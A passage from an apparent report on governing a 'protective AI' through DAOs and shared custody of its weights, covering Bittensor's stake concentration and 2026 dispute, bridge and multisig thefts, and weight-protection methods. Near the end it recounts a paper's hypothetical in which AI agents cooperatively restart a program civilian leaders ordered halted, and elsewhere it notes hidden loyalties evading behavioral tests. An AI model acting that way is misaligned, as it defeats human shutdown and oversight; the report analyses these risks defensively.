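Suppose two miners, X and Y, do equally good work. Honest validators give each a score of 0.5, but one validator secretly owns Y and gives Y a 1 and X a 0. The result depends on how much stake the dishonest validator has.

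| | Cheat has 25% of the stake | Cheat has 60% of the stake |
|---|---|---|
| Median score for X | 0.5 | 0 |
| Median score for Y | 0.5 | 1 |
| Y's share of the pay without the cut | 62.5% | 80% |
| Y's share of the pay with the cut | 57% | 100% |

The method restrains a cheat who holds a minority of the stake, but it favors one who holds a majority, because it then treats the honest scores for X as too high and cuts them to zero.

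Validators also earn more when their scores agree with the stake-weighted majority. This discourages careless scoring but rewards validators who copy everyone else, a practice Lui and Sun want to discourage. If a network like this paid people to judge whether a protective AI had treated someone fairly, a validator who disagreed with the largest stakeholders would lose income even when right.

### Who holds the stake

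Lui and Sun collected about 6.7 million daily records from all 64 active subnets, covering March 2023 to February 12, 2025. In the median subnet, the top 1 percent of wallets held 90 percent of the stake. The top 1 percent held less than half in only three subnets. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 percent of wallets held a majority of the stake, which would be at most four wallets in a subnet of 500.

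Both authors work for FLock.io, another decentralized AI company, which gives them an interest in finding fault with Bittensor. Their headline figure also somewhat overstates the concentration because it includes miners, who do the work rather than vote on it with stake. Among validators alone, the top 1 percent held a median of 66 percent, which is still very concentrated.

Rewards correlated more strongly with stake than with performance. Among validators, the correlation between stake and reward was between 0.80 and 0.95 in most subnets, compared with about 0.5 between performance and reward. Among miners, the correlation between performance and reward was only 0.1 to 0.3. This is partly by design, since Bittensor intends stake to earn a return. The performance scores are also imperfect because they measure how far validators agree about a participant rather than the quality of the work.

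Larger and older subnets were less concentrated. After about six months, a standard index of concentration leveled off near the value that 12 or 13 equal holders would produce. To reduce concentration faster, Lui and Sun propose ignoring any stake above a cap, set at the 88th percentile. In their data, the cap increased the number of wallets needed for a majority. But a large holder could get around it by splitting their stake among many wallets.

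Bittensor has changed since the period these figures cover. Until February 2025, the 64 largest validators decided how to divide new TAO among the subnets. A redesign introduced the day after the data end made each subnet's share depend on the stake people place in it. The number of subnets has also doubled, to 128 in April 2026, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's Two-Front Governance Crisis*. Lui and Sun found that new subnets start out concentrated. If that is still true, many of the added subnets were probably easy to dominate at first, while some of the original 64 may have become harder to dominate.

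A majority of the stake in a subnet decides which miners get paid. It does not bring any power to change Bittensor's software.

### Who can change the software

At first, one cryptographic key controlled every administrative action on Bittensor, including upgrades to the blockchain's code. Anyone who stole the key could have taken over the network. Bittensor's *Governance* (2024) describes the arrangement that followed as the first stage of a move from foundation control to community ownership.

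Bittensor's arrangement had two chambers. The Triumvirate consisted of three employees of the Opentensor Foundation, the organization behind Bittensor, and only they could make proposals. The Senate had up to 12 seats for the validators who attracted the most stake. Each senator needed more than 2 percent of all stake, and when the Senate was full, a validator with more stake could replace the senator with the least. A proposal needed approval from more than half the senators, and then a member of the Triumvirate had to trigger its execution.

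Token holders could influence the Senate by choosing where to delegate. The Senate could block a change that the foundation wanted, but could not propose or carry out changes itself. This was still a real check, because an attacker would have had to corrupt a member of the Triumvirate and also control a majority of the Senate.

By mid-2026 the developers had removed the Senate's voting function from the software, according to a later version of the same page, Bittensor's *Governance*, which states, "There is no on-chain voting today." The Triumvirate can upgrade the network directly through a multisig that requires any two of three foundation keys. In documentation from the spring of 2026, Bittensor called this a "centralized model" that had helped get the network started but had to change.

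An attacker could rewrite Bittensor's software with the approval of two key holders, without owning any tokens. Even someone who bought every TAO in circulation would need two key holders to agree to an upgrade.

### The April 2026 dispute

Covenant AI ran three of Bittensor's best-known subnets, Templar, Basilica and Grail. It also organized more than 70 independent contributors who trained Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion weights, on ordinary hardware. The crypto news outlet Unchained calls this the largest decentralized training run of its kind and credits it with a 90 percent rise in TAO's price in March 2026.

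On April 9, Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving. Bittensor's promise that no single entity controlled it was "a lie," Dare wrote in a statement quoted in The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Dare alleged that Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of Bittensor, controlled the Triumvirate in practice and changed the network whenever he liked. According to Dare, Steeves had also acted against Covenant in four ways:

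- He suspended the TAO payments to its subnets.
- He took away its power to moderate its own community channels.
- He retired infrastructure that its subnets used, without consulting anyone.
- He sold large amounts of tokens during disagreements to put financial pressure on the company.

On the same day, a new website, Tao Papers, published what it described as internal documents and blockchain evidence from several whistleblowers. According to Unchained, the site's main claim is that 38 of Bittensor's 41 upgrades between 2023 and 2026 came from infrastructure Steeves controlled. The other two key holders allegedly added their signatures within minutes, with no public discussion.

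In the responses that The Block and Unchained reported, Steeves did not answer the charges. He wrote that the episode would lead to the first "headless" subnets and that Bittensor would "invent lock-based subnet ownership," which would tie control of a subnet to committing tokens long-term. Others criticized Covenant for leaving without warning its own community. Mark Jeffrey, a partner at an investment fund focused on Bittensor, said the network was much more than one subnet and would carry on.

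BlockEden.xyz, which sells technical services to blockchain projects, reports that Dare shut down the three subnets and sold about 37,000 TAO, worth some $10.2 million. The reported sale is unsurprising given that Dare had decided to leave the project, but it came when it would also hurt other holders, and Dare had accused Steeves of hurting others by selling tokens. One company was also able to close three prominent subnets on its own, so Bittensor's founders were not the only ones with that kind of power.

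TAO fell about 15 percent within two hours, from $338 to $285, and had recovered to $294 when The Block updated its report. BlockEden.xyz reports a fall of 25 to 27 percent over a longer period, with a low of about $253. Both accounts could be correct if the price fell again after the first recovery.

Bittensor's own documentation confirms that three people appointed by the foundation could change the network without a vote. For a protective AI, that undisputed fact matters more than how much of the accusation is true. The documentation does not show that Steeves told the other two what to sign. The Tao Papers figures would be strong evidence that he did if they are correct, but they came from anonymous sources during a dispute, and key holders who sign within minutes may have discussed the upgrade privately beforehand.

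A wealthy holder could have applied some of the alleged pressure without a privileged key. Since the redesign, a subnet's income has depended on the stake behind it, so withdrawing support and selling could reduce that income. None of the three accounts of the dispute mentions a vote of TAO holders on the payments, the community channels or anything else Dare complained about.

### Changes since the dispute

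A week before Covenant left, the foundation had transferred nine of Bittensor's code repositories to a new organization called Latent 11, including the main command-line program and the toolkit that developers use to connect their programs to the network. BlockEden.xyz points out that no other team maintains an alternative to these tools, whereas at least five independent teams write the software that runs Ethereum. Anyone can copy published code, but most people who run a miner or validator will install whatever the official source releases, so the transfer gave one organization a good deal of influence.

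It did not affect the three keys. BlockEden.xyz also writes that Bittensor's governance moved onto the blockchain in February, when Steeves gave up his formal position, and that no central entity could override it after that. Bittensor's documentation contradicts this and is the better source on who holds its keys.

Steeves set out the plan for lock-based ownership at a public meeting in mid-April. Each subnet now has its own token, called alpha. Under the proposal, anyone could compete to own a subnet by locking up alpha for months or years. A lock would start with a conviction score equal to the amount locked, and the score would decline steadily to zero by the time the lock ended:

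Conviction = tokens locked × (time remaining ÷ original length of the lock)

Someone who locked 100,000 alpha for 200 days would have a score of 75,000 after 50 days and 50,000 after 100. Every 30 days, the person with the highest score, averaged over time, would become the subnet's owner. The three subnets that Covenant had run would be the first to use the system.

Under this plan, unlike the arrangement Dare described, investors would see well in advance that an owner's commitment was running out, and a founder could not remove an owner simply because the two had fallen out. But ownership would still go to whoever could afford to lock up the most tokens for the longest time, so, like time-weighted voting, the plan would not keep out a patient government. It also covers only individual subnets, which depend on network software that the key holders can change.

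A separate plan would replace the Triumvirate's direct control of that software. Work on it had started before the dispute. In February 2026, TAO Daily's *Church of Rao Calls for Broader Community Input* described a draft in which accounts mostly controlled by the foundation would have the sole right to make proposals. Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) describes a later version, in which a proposal would go through the following steps:

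1. One of up to 20 approved proposers submits a change.
2. At least two of the three members of the Triumvirate approve it within seven days.
3. Up to 32 reviewers then examine it. Half of them are the largest stakers, and the other half own the subnets with the most highly priced tokens.
4. The change takes effect after 24 hours unless at least 51 percent of the reviewers object. The wait grows to as much as two days as objections come in, and 75 percent approval ends it at once.

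The plan includes some of the protections that DAOs have learned to use. It averages stakers' balances over time and requires new candidates to wait about 30 days before becoming eligible, so nobody could qualify with a flash loan. A subnet must be at least 180 days old to qualify its owner for a seat. The list of reviewers is fixed when each review begins, so nobody can join partway through to change the result.

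The weak point is that a proposal would pass by default unless enough reviewers objected. Low turnout in a DAO can keep a proposal from reaching its quorum, but here inattention would help it pass. If all 32 seats were filled and 15 reviewers did not respond, the other 17 would all have to object to stop the change, and they might have only about a day to start. The 2022 attack on YAM went unnoticed for two days. Ordinary TAO holders would have no vote at any stage, although those who delegate might affect which stakers get seats.

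Bittensor has been slow to put the plan into effect. A preview of its documentation, also titled Bittensor's *Governance*, stated that the system was live as of June 24, 2026. But the published plan, last updated on August 3, still warned that the system was not yet in use on the main network and that the reviewers would provide no check on the Triumvirate until their seats were filled. Four months after the dispute, the formal power to change the software had not changed hands since Dare complained about it.

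### One attacker in three organizations

The Artificial Superintelligence Alliance is a group of crypto projects that aim to build advanced AI without central control. Over the weekend of September 19 and 20, 2026, one attacker stole from three of its members, Fetch.ai, NuNet and SingularityNET. White reports in *Single attacker steals $2.25 million from three crypto projects* that the thefts all took place within a day.

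The attack used bridges, services that let people move tokens between blockchains. A bridge typically holds tokens on one blockchain and releases or creates matching ones on another when it receives a valid signature from its operators. According to *$2M stolen in triple attack on Fetch.ai, NuNet, and SingularityNET* (Toon, 2026), the attacker first took 8.7 million FET tokens from Fetch.ai's bridge and created 400 million of NuNet's tokens. Hours later, the attacker used SingularityNET's bridge to create 900 million of its AGIX tokens and 500 million each of two other tokens.

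Most of the counterfeit tokens were nearly worthless. The attacker sold the genuine FET for 523 ether, about $1.2 million, but got only 183 ether for all the newly created tokens sold. Half a billion of one token sold for $30. PeckShield valued the attacker's remaining holdings at almost $17 million, but selling that many tokens would have destroyed their price, as the Beanstalk attacker had found with Beans.

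Rekt traces the theft to SingularityNET's cloud infrastructure, the rented computers that ran its services. The attacker got into these systems, and valid bridge signatures then authorized the new tokens. The bridge contracts worked as designed, since they could check that a signature was genuine but not whether its owner had meant to give it.

The attacker had also emptied 16 wallets and later took almost $290,000 from a contract that paid staff. White says the wallets belonged to all three companies, but the published evidence for this is incomplete. The analytics firm Bitquery, whose report Toon summarizes, had previously identified only four of them, as staff wallets at SingularityNET or NuNet. Still, the thefts affected all three projects, and Bitquery concluded that the attacker had deep access to their connected systems. It also warned that the projects had not replaced most of their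 signing keys.

This was theft rather than capture. It involved no token vote, so a perfectly even distribution of FET or AGIX would not have prevented it. But the power to create tokens could become a means of capture if those tokens carried votes. This attacker needed only access to the right computers to create tokens, and did not first have to win a vote, as the attackers at Build Finance and Hifi Finance did.

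The three organizations in this case were also less independent than they looked. If all three had to approve updates to a protective AI, and one intruder could reach all their keys, requiring three signatures would provide little more protection than requiring one.

### Control outside the token vote

People can trade a network's tokens widely while a few insiders keep control of everything it needs to run. The table lists what they controlled, or allegedly controlled, at Bittensor and in the alliance, and how someone could use the same power against a protective AI.

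| Source of control | Who had it | How it could be used against a protective AI |
|---|---|---|
| Keys that upgrade the software | Three people appointed by Bittensor's foundation | To install a version that token holders never approved |
| Official code repositories | Latent 11 | To hide a change in tools that operators install routinely |
| Funding | Bittensor's large stakers and, according to Dare, Steeves | To cut off the team that maintains the AI's protections |
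| Community channels | According to Dare, Steeves | To keep members from warning one another |
| Cloud accounts and signing keys | Staff of the alliance's projects | To sign approvals that the organizations never gave |

Control of community channels matters too, because the warning that saved hyUSD went out on Telegram, and an attacker who controlled that channel could have deleted it.

Founders often have good reasons for keeping such powers. Someone must repair a young network's faults quickly, and its first token holders may be few, inexperienced or absent. Giving token holders full control on the first day would also expose the network to the cheap purchases of voting power that emptied BonkDAO and Term Finance. But founders usually decide for themselves when the network is ready for token-holder control. Bittensor described its 2024 rules as the first step toward community ownership,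 and less than two years later its token holders had less formal power than before.

None of these networks runs a protective AI. The fight at Bittensor was largely about money and status, and the thief in September wanted money. There is no sign that anyone in either case changed how an AI treats the people who rely on it. Both cases are also poor evidence about token voting, because token holders had no vote that could have decided the outcome. Better examples are hard to find. Allen and colleagues conclude that mainstream AI developers have not really adopted decentralized governance, and note that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only."

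It is also unclear whether a binding vote would have served Bittensor's users better. If stake is still distributed as it was in early 2025, moving control from three key holders to the token holders might give it to a few dozen large investors. An attacker would then have to corrupt more people, which is an improvement, but investors can sell their votes to a stranger, while the foundation at least knows who holds its keys.

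Users could check who controls a token-governed AI by asking whether token holders can make a change that the founders oppose. A DAO could test this before anyone relies on the AI. Its members might vote to replace one of the people who hold the update keys, or to move the model to a different data center, and see whether the change happens without the founders' help. If the founders have to carry out the decision themselves, they can refuse.

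## Dividing custody of the model among several parties

A DAO's vote about an AI model has no effect until someone loads different weights onto a machine. Suppose the members of a protective AI's DAO vote to keep version 12, and their contract publishes that version's hash. The company that runs the data center has a copy of the weights, and could retrain it to obey one ministry and run it under the same name. The contract could confiscate the company's deposit once somebody proved the switch, but the ministry could reimburse the company.

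Several methods are meant to take this choice away from the operator. They divide the key that approves updates, divide the model itself, keep the weights hidden while the model runs, or use hardware that proves which model it is running.

### A divided signing key

The least demanding method divides control over updates. The data center's software installs a new version only if it carries a valid digital signature, and *n* institutions share the signing key so that any *k* of them can sign together. A multisig has much the same effect, but its members hold separate keys and a smart contract counts their signatures.

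Adi Shamir published the standard way of dividing a secret in 1979. With *k* = 2, it works like drawing a straight line. The secret is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each party receives one other point on the line. Any two parties can draw the line and read off the secret. One point alone is useless, because some line connects it to every possible secret. For larger thresholds, the line becomes a curve with random coefficients *a*:

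*f*(*x*) = secret + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*ₖ₋₁*x*ᵏ⁻¹

Party 1 receives *f*(1), party 2 receives *f*(2), and so on. In a threshold signature, the parties never reconstruct the key. Each makes a partial signature with its own share, and *k* partial signatures combine into a complete one.

This requires a few short messages per update, but it works only on machines that check the signature. An operator with a readable copy of the weights can delete the check. Encrypting the weights and dividing the decryption key among the institutions helps only until they first decrypt the model, because an operator who can read the decrypted weights can save them.

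### Dividing the model

An operator who never has the whole model cannot save a copy of it. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) proposes giving each party some of the model's layers, the stages through which it processes an input. For example, Alice runs the first layer and sends the result to Bob, who runs the rest. Neither can use or train the model without the other.

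Splitting adds little computation, but the protection is limited. If Bob has the training data, he can replace Alice's layer with a blank one and retrain. Martic and colleagues therefore measure security as a ratio:

Hardness = expected cost of restoring the original performance ÷ cost of the original training

A hardness of 0 means that replacing the missing part takes no work, and 1 means that it takes as much work as training the whole model from scratch. The researchers erased parts of image classifiers and game-playing agents and retrained them, and the game-playing agents were harder to restore. The type and position of the missing layers mattered more than how many weights they contained, so an institution with a tenth of the weights does not necessarily have a tenth of the control. These results give only an upper limit on hardness, because an attacker might find a faster way to retrain.

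Splitting the model also lets any party veto any answer. If nine institutions each hold a different part of a protective AI, any one of them can shut it down. Storing each part at several institutions solves this, but makes it easier for an attacker to collect all the parts.

Another problem is that distance between servers slows the model. In *Secure Multiparty Generative AI*, Shrestha, Ravichandran and Kim (2024) split Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with eight billion weights, across servers connected by the internet. The model produced about 40 words or word fragments per second on one machine, but only about one per second when divided between two groups of servers. Each group had three servers running the same layers, and the system accepted a result only if most of them agreed. This check would expose a server running altered weights as long as the other two were honest.

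However, the model's owner kept the first and last layers, and only the owner knew which server ran which part. The design protects an owner from untrustworthy servers, but a federation would still have to divide the owner's role to protect the public from the owner.

### Computing on hidden weights

Secure multi-party computation splits every number in the model into shares held by different parties. Three parties could store a weight of 7 as 12, −9 and 4, which add up to 7 but individually look random. To add two hidden numbers, each party adds its shares of them. Multiplication is harder because the parties have to exchange messages, and a large language model performs billions of multiplications for each word.

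*FuseFSS* (2026) runs BERT-large, a 2018 language model, across two servers. BERT-large has about 340 million weights, while the largest models today have a trillion or more. Processing a short text of 128 word fragments took 3 seconds and 2.4 gigabytes of traffic, and the servers needed 37 gigabytes of key material in advance for that one text. An earlier system took 4 seconds and needed 49 gigabytes of keys.

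The security proof for *FuseFSS* also assumes that both servers follow the procedure, even if they try to learn more than they should, and a captured institution might not follow it. Adding parties slows the computation further. In *Federated Inference* (2026), small models took under a second with two parties and several seconds with five, even without network delay. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) tested up to 63 parties, so nine institutions would not be too many in principle. But for now, this method suits a small component, such as a filter that screens requests, better than a whole protective AI.

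### Hardware that proves what it runs

Trusted hardware, the protected kind of processor that also makes dark DAOs possible, offers a much faster way to hide weights. It works through attestation:

1. The processor calculates a hash of the software and the encrypted weights that the operator has loaded.
2. It signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. The institutions check the signature and compare the hash with the version they approved.
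4. If it matches, *k* of them release their shares of the decryption key to the protected part of the processor, where the operator cannot read or change the weights.

In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), measuring a model with seven to nine billion weights took about a minute. After this one-time measurement, hardware attestation added only about 0.1 percent to the computing time. Measuring a model with a trillion weights at the same rate would take about two hours, which is acceptable for an update every few weeks.

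The institutions have to trust the hardware manufacturer. A government that could make the manufacturer sign false reports could deceive every institution at once. Researchers have also repeatedly found flaws in the protected areas of ordinary processors. Attestation covers only the machine that provides it, so an operator could keep the approved model running for inspectors and send selected users to a different one. To prevent this, users' own software has to check the attestation before it sends a question.

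| Method | What it hides | Who must cooperate | Cost | What a dishonest operator could still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold signature | The signing key | *k* of *n* parties, for each update | Negligible | Run altered weights on a machine that skips the check |
| Model splitting | Each party's layers from the others | A holder of every part, for each answer | Little extra computation, but about 40 times slower in one test over the internet | Retrain the missing layers |
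| Secure multi-party computation | All the weights | All the parties, or a set number of them, for each answer | Seconds and gigabytes for a short text on a small model | Depart from the procedure, if the proof assumes honesty |
| Trusted hardware | The weights from the operator | *k* of *n* parties to release the key, plus the chip's manufacturer | About a minute at the start, then about 0.1% | Send users to another machine |

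The most practical combination at present is probably a divided key with trusted hardware. The key requires *k* institutions to approve each update, and the hardware keeps an operator from altering or copying what they approved.

### Unextractable Protocol Models

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer design meant to make splitting a model among strangers safe. It starts from the premise that people will not pool hundreds of millions of dollars to train a model if any participant can take it and sell access separately. Splitting the model does not fully prevent this, because an attacker can repeatedly leave and rejoin under new names, collecting different parts until they have them all.

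Their solution is to keep changing the parts so that old and new ones do not fit together. Suppose one participant's outgoing weights are *V* and the next participant's incoming weights are *U*. The first participant generates a random matrix *T*, a grid of numbers that scrambles whatever it multiplies, and its inverse *T*⁻¹, which undoes the scrambling. The first participant multiplies *V* by *T*, the second multiplies *U* by *T*⁻¹, and both delete the matrices. The two changes cancel out:

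(*VT*)(*T*⁻¹*U*) = *VU*

The participants scramble the model's weights many times an hour without changing its answers, so someone who copies the first part at noon and the second part at one o'clock has weights that do not match. Newcomers must also wait for two rounds, which stops an attacker from collecting parts in consecutive rounds and working out the difference.

Long and colleagues tested this on language models with 0.5 billion and 1 billion weights. The models' performance was almost unchanged after 10,000 rounds, provided a high-precision copy of each part was available to stop rounding errors from building up. With a new round every 30 seconds, answers took about 3 percent longer, and the model needed 0.1 percent more bandwidth and 10 percent more graphics memory. In separate tests on three sizes of GPT-2, an older model, training took 1.6 percent longer and worked as well as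 usual.

The researchers then simulated an attacker who had collected every part of the model, but from different rounds. The assembled model performed no better than an untrained one. Repairing it took at least 60 percent of the computing power needed to train a model from scratch. That would deter most thieves, though not a government that could afford to train its own.

The protection depends heavily on how many computers the attacker controls. The paper gives this formula for the chance of collecting a usable set within *T* rounds, where *p* is the attacker's share of the computers, *R* the number of copies of each part and *S* the number of parts:

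Chance of extraction = 1 − (1 − (1 − (1 − *p*)³ᴿ)ˢ)ᵀ⁻²

Suppose a model is divided into ten parts, with five copies of each, and computers are randomly reassigned every round. An attacker with 1 percent of the computers would have about a 0.3 percent chance of succeeding over a million rounds, or nearly a year. With 5 percent, the attacker would probably succeed within a day, so an honest majority is not enough on its own. Long and colleagues suggest making computers keep the part they first receive, which would make such an attack much harder.

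The design has so far been tested only in simulations on a single machine. It prevents copying but not tampering, and it relies on a separate system to confirm that participants do their work correctly.

The main drawback for a protective AI is that nobody can inspect or disable the weights, as Long and colleagues acknowledge. A government could not seize the model or order one company to switch it off, but auditors could not examine its internals for a hidden loyalty either. Long and colleagues suggest that a varied group of participants monitor the model's behavior and publish the results. That would help detect obvious changes, but a well-hidden loyalty can pass behavioral tests. A federation using this design would need an agreed way to assemble a copy for auditors, and an attacker could steal that copy.

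### The arithmetic of a threshold

Under threshold control, at least *k* of *n* parties must approve a change. An attacker must control *k* parties to push through a change and *n* − *k* + 1 to block one, since that leaves the others one short of the threshold.

Suppose nine institutions share control, and each has a 10 percent chance of being under an attacker's control, independently of the others. The chance that at least *k* of them are is:

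P(capture) = Σ C(9, *i*) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9⁹⁻ⁱ, adding up the terms from *i* = *k* to 9

Here C(9, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* institutions out of nine. With a threshold of five, the chance is about 0.09 percent. If there is also a 2 percent chance of a single event that compromises all nine, such as a flaw in software they all use, the total becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0009, or about 2.1 percent, more than 20 times as high.

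| Threshold | Parties needed to push through an update | Parties needed to block one | Chance of capture, independent risks | Chance of capture with a 2% shared risk | Chance of blocking, independent risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 9 | 3 | 7 | 5.3% | 7.2% | Under 0.001% |
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 5 | 0.09% | 2.1% | 0.09% |
| 7 of 9 | 7 | 3 | Under 0.001% | 2.0% | 5.3% |
| 9 of 9 | 9 | 1 | Under 0.001% | 2.0% | 61% |

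Raising the threshold to seven of the nine institutions nearly eliminates the independent risk of capture, but it hardly changes the total risk and lets any three institutions block every update. Adding members does not help much either, since the total risk is still 2.0 percent when eight of 15 institutions must agree. Halving the shared risk, with the original nine institutions and threshold of five, would reduce the total to about 1.1 percent.

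The last column understates the danger of obstruction, because even an honest party can block an update if it has lost its key, closed for a holiday or failed to agree internally.

The risk of theft also grows over time if the shares never change. If each institution has a 10 percent chance every year of losing its share of the key to an attacker, the chance that the attacker has at least five of the nine shares after ten years is about 83 percent. The institutions can reduce this risk by regularly replacing their shares with new ones for the same key that do not work with the old ones, much as participants in the Unextractable Protocol Models design keep changing their weights. Replacing the shares every year would cut the ten-year risk to about 0.9 percent, leaving aside causes that could expose several shares at once.

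### Genuine signatures on the wrong transaction

Two large thefts show how a shared cause can defeat a multisig without anyone stealing a key.

On July 18, 2024, thieves took about $235 million from WazirX, an Indian cryptocurrency exchange. mudit.blog's *WazirX hacked but Liminal is to blame?* explains that the money was in a multisig wallet that required four of six signatures. WazirX held five of the keys, and Liminal, a company it paid to help protect its funds, held the sixth. Normally three WazirX signers approved a payment, and Liminal then checked it against WazirX's policies before signing. The attackers obtained four signatures on a transaction that replaced the wallet's code, which let them move the money without any of the keys.

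The two companies blamed each other. Liminal said the attacker had compromised the WazirX signers' computers and swapped the contents of the transactions they signed. It said its system rejected one altered transaction and the signer saw only an error message, but the attacker already had the signature. Inc42's *WazirX's Crypto Heist* reports WazirX's reply that none of those computers were compromised, and that Liminal should have blocked the transaction because its destination was not on the approved list. The blog's conclusion that both were at fault is more convincing, because the theft needed signatures from both.

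Bybit, a larger exchange, lost about $1.5 billion in ether in February 2025. The attackers, whom the FBI linked to North Korea, first compromised a developer's computer at Safe, which made the wallet software Bybit used. They then changed Safe's website so that Bybit's signers saw a routine transfer between the exchange's own wallets while approving a change to the wallet's code that gave the attackers control. The signers' devices did not show the transaction in a form they could easily check.

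A higher threshold would probably not have saved Bybit, because further signers using the same website would have seen the same false transfer. WazirX's six signatures came from only two organizations. In both cases, the approvals needed for an ordinary payment were enough to hand over the entire wallet.

Institutions guarding an AI could make the same mistake. If all nine see the hash of an update on the same website, one intruder can show them all a false hash. Each institution should obtain the file separately, calculate the hash on its own equipment, and compare its result with the others' results through another channel. Changes to the custody rules, such as who holds the keys, should need more signatures and a longer delay than routine updates. A rejected signature should trigger an investigation, since the attacker may be able to use it later.

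If nine institutions automatically signed whatever arrived from the developer, they would provide no more protection than the developer's own security. The $6.3 billion theft of October 2026 illustrates the risk of automatic signing. Binance found no evidence that anyone had stolen a private key. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) explains that exchanges keep some wallets ready to pay out without human approval, and that Binance's own systems signed what the attacker wrote. The theft was not a failure of shared custody, because no group of people had to agree to the payments.

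### A federation of named institutions

Courts, universities and civil-society groups have some advantages over token holders as guardians of a protective AI. Nobody can buy their seats anonymously on an exchange, borrow them for an hour or rent them through a vote market. An institution that signs a harmful update can face a lawsuit, lose its funding or have to explain itself to its members. It can also employ people to read the evaluators' findings, which few small token holders would do.

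Outsiders can gain influence over a seat even when seats are not traded on an open market. A donor who provides half of a university's research budget has influence over it, and a government may appoint its president. Gaining influence this way is slower than buying tokens, but the influence lasts longer. An attacker might also need to corrupt only the one employee who looks after the key, so each institution should require several of its own people to approve a signature.

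Pressure from a common government is the most serious risk. If five of the nine institutions are in one country, a single law or secret court order could direct all five to sign. Legal accountability then works in the attacker's favor, because the institutions would be punished for refusing. Spreading the seats across countries helps, and the threshold determines how widely to spread them. To prevent one government from either pushing through an update or blocking one, no country should have more than this many seats:

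Maximum seats per country = (the smaller of *k* and *n* − *k* + 1) − 1

With nine institutions and a threshold of five, the limit is four institutions per country, so three countries are enough. Raising the threshold to seven lowers the limit to two per country, and the federation then needs at least five countries. Close allies that share intelligence and enforce one another's court orders should probably count as one country.

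The same limit applies to suppliers. If five institutions use the same signing device or store their keys with the same cloud company, that supplier can be as powerful as five members. Some dependencies are hard to avoid, because only a few companies make advanced AI chips or run data centers large enough for the biggest models. The federation can at least list each member's suppliers and publish the largest number of seats that any one supplier could affect.

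Collusion can also happen without bribery or threats. Nine institutions that know one another well may start to approve whatever the most expert member recommends. They may also agree openly to weaken a protection because they share a political outlook that many of the AI's users do not. Choosing members from opposing traditions would reduce this danger, though it would also slow agreement on repairs. In Bittensor, two of three foundation keys can change the software, but requiring more than one key may not spread power much when one body appoints all the key holders.

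### Keeping a way to recover

Some institutions will probably fail eventually, so a federation also needs a way to regain control. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* gives a precise condition for this. The rightful authority lists the failures it wants to survive, including possible combinations. For each failure or combination, it must have a recovery path that still works and that the group running the system cannot change, suppress, impersonate or revoke. The path's power supply, staff, identity checks and service providers must all meet the same standard.

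No single path has to survive every failure. Different paths can cover different cases, provided that the people in charge know which to use. What matters is whether any one coalition can disable them all. Consider a federation whose AI runs at a company called X:

| Path to recovery | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Five institutions sign a return to the previous version | Company X and login service L |
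| A custodian starts a backup at another company, Y | Company Y and login service L |
| Company X's engineers install an offline copy at a university | Company X and the university |

Together, X and L can disable all three recovery paths. X can stop the first and third, and L can stop the first and second. If X owns L, one company can make recovery impossible, even though it has no seat in the federation and no share of the key.

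Stopping a captured model may not be enough either. The paper analyzes a hypothetical military computing system run by five AI agents, after civilian leaders have ordered a dangerous program to stop. No agent can defeat the order alone, but ten of the 31 possible groups of agents can. In the smallest such group, one agent marks the program as critical and creates a standby copy, and another restarts it, both using permissions they legitimately have. If the civilians notice and stop the program again, the second agent can restart it unless they have also revoked that agent's permission to do so. The paper derives this by hand, without an experiment, so it shows that such a failure is possible but not how common it would be.

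A federation could prevent this by revoking a captured version's decryption key by the time it orders the halt, so that operators cannot reload that version. It should also review emergency permissions in combination. In the paper's example, four such permissions are each harmless alone, but two of the six possible pairs allow the program to restart, and each of those pairs combines permissions from different offices.

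Keeping independent backups for recovery requires more copies of the weights in more places, and each copy is another target for theft. The Unextractable Protocol Models design is meant to prevent a complete copy from ever existing. For a protective AI, it seems better to keep encrypted backups in several countries and split the decryption key among the institutions. A federation with no backup might be unable to replace a captured model, and a stolen backup would be useless without enough shares of the key.

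## Voting rules other than one token, one vote

If the institutions that share custody of an AI model carry out a DAO's votes, an attacker can try to win a vote instead of stealing their keys. Under one token, one vote, winning depends largely on money. DAOs and researchers have tried several other voting rules, and each blocks some attacks while making others easier.

### Reputation that members cannot sell

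Some DAOs award non-transferable votes for contributions. DAOstack, a platform that hosted 92 DAOs between 2019 and 2023, called these votes Reputation. Each DAO gave Reputation to its first members, and later to anyone its members voted to reward. Because Reputation could not be transferred, an attacker could not acquire it on an exchange, as an attacker did with BonkDAO's votes in two days, or borrow it across a snapshot.

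DxDAO, which developed trading software, was the platform's most active DAO. Its largest voter held about 5 percent of the votes, according to Pahari and colleagues. In the median token DAO that Madhwal and colleagues measured, the largest delegate held 42 percent.

*The rise and fall of DAOstack* (Davó et al., 2025) found that 16 of DxDAO's 489 members on Ethereum held a majority of the Reputation. No single member dominated, but most had almost none, and few of them voted. Including a second version on another blockchain, DxDAO had 575 members, and an average of 0.8 percent of them, or about five people, took part in each vote.

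| DAO on DAOstack | Members | Smallest group with a majority | Gini coefficient | Members who voted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DxDAO (on Ethereum) | 489 | 16 | 0.90 | 27% |
| necDAO | 140 | 5 | 0.89 | 28% |
| Genesis Alpha | 268 | 62 | 0.38 | 48% |
| dOrg (March 2020 version) | 31 | 3 | 0.71 | 55% |
| Kyber trial | 4,946 | 711 | 0.51 | 1% |

Voting power at Kyber looks evenly spread because its organizers automatically added thousands of members with preset voting power, but hardly any of them used it. Genesis Alpha, which helped govern DAOstack itself, had evenly spread voting power and high turnout, but it still disbanded in 2020 because its participants and the DAOstack team wanted different things.

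The median Nakamoto coefficient is between 4 and 5 across the 26 active DAOs that Davó et al. list, compared with 2 in the token DAOs. This is weak evidence for reputation voting because the two studies cover different years, one counts all Reputation while the other counts only delegated tokens, and many of the DAOs on DAOstack were tiny experiments.

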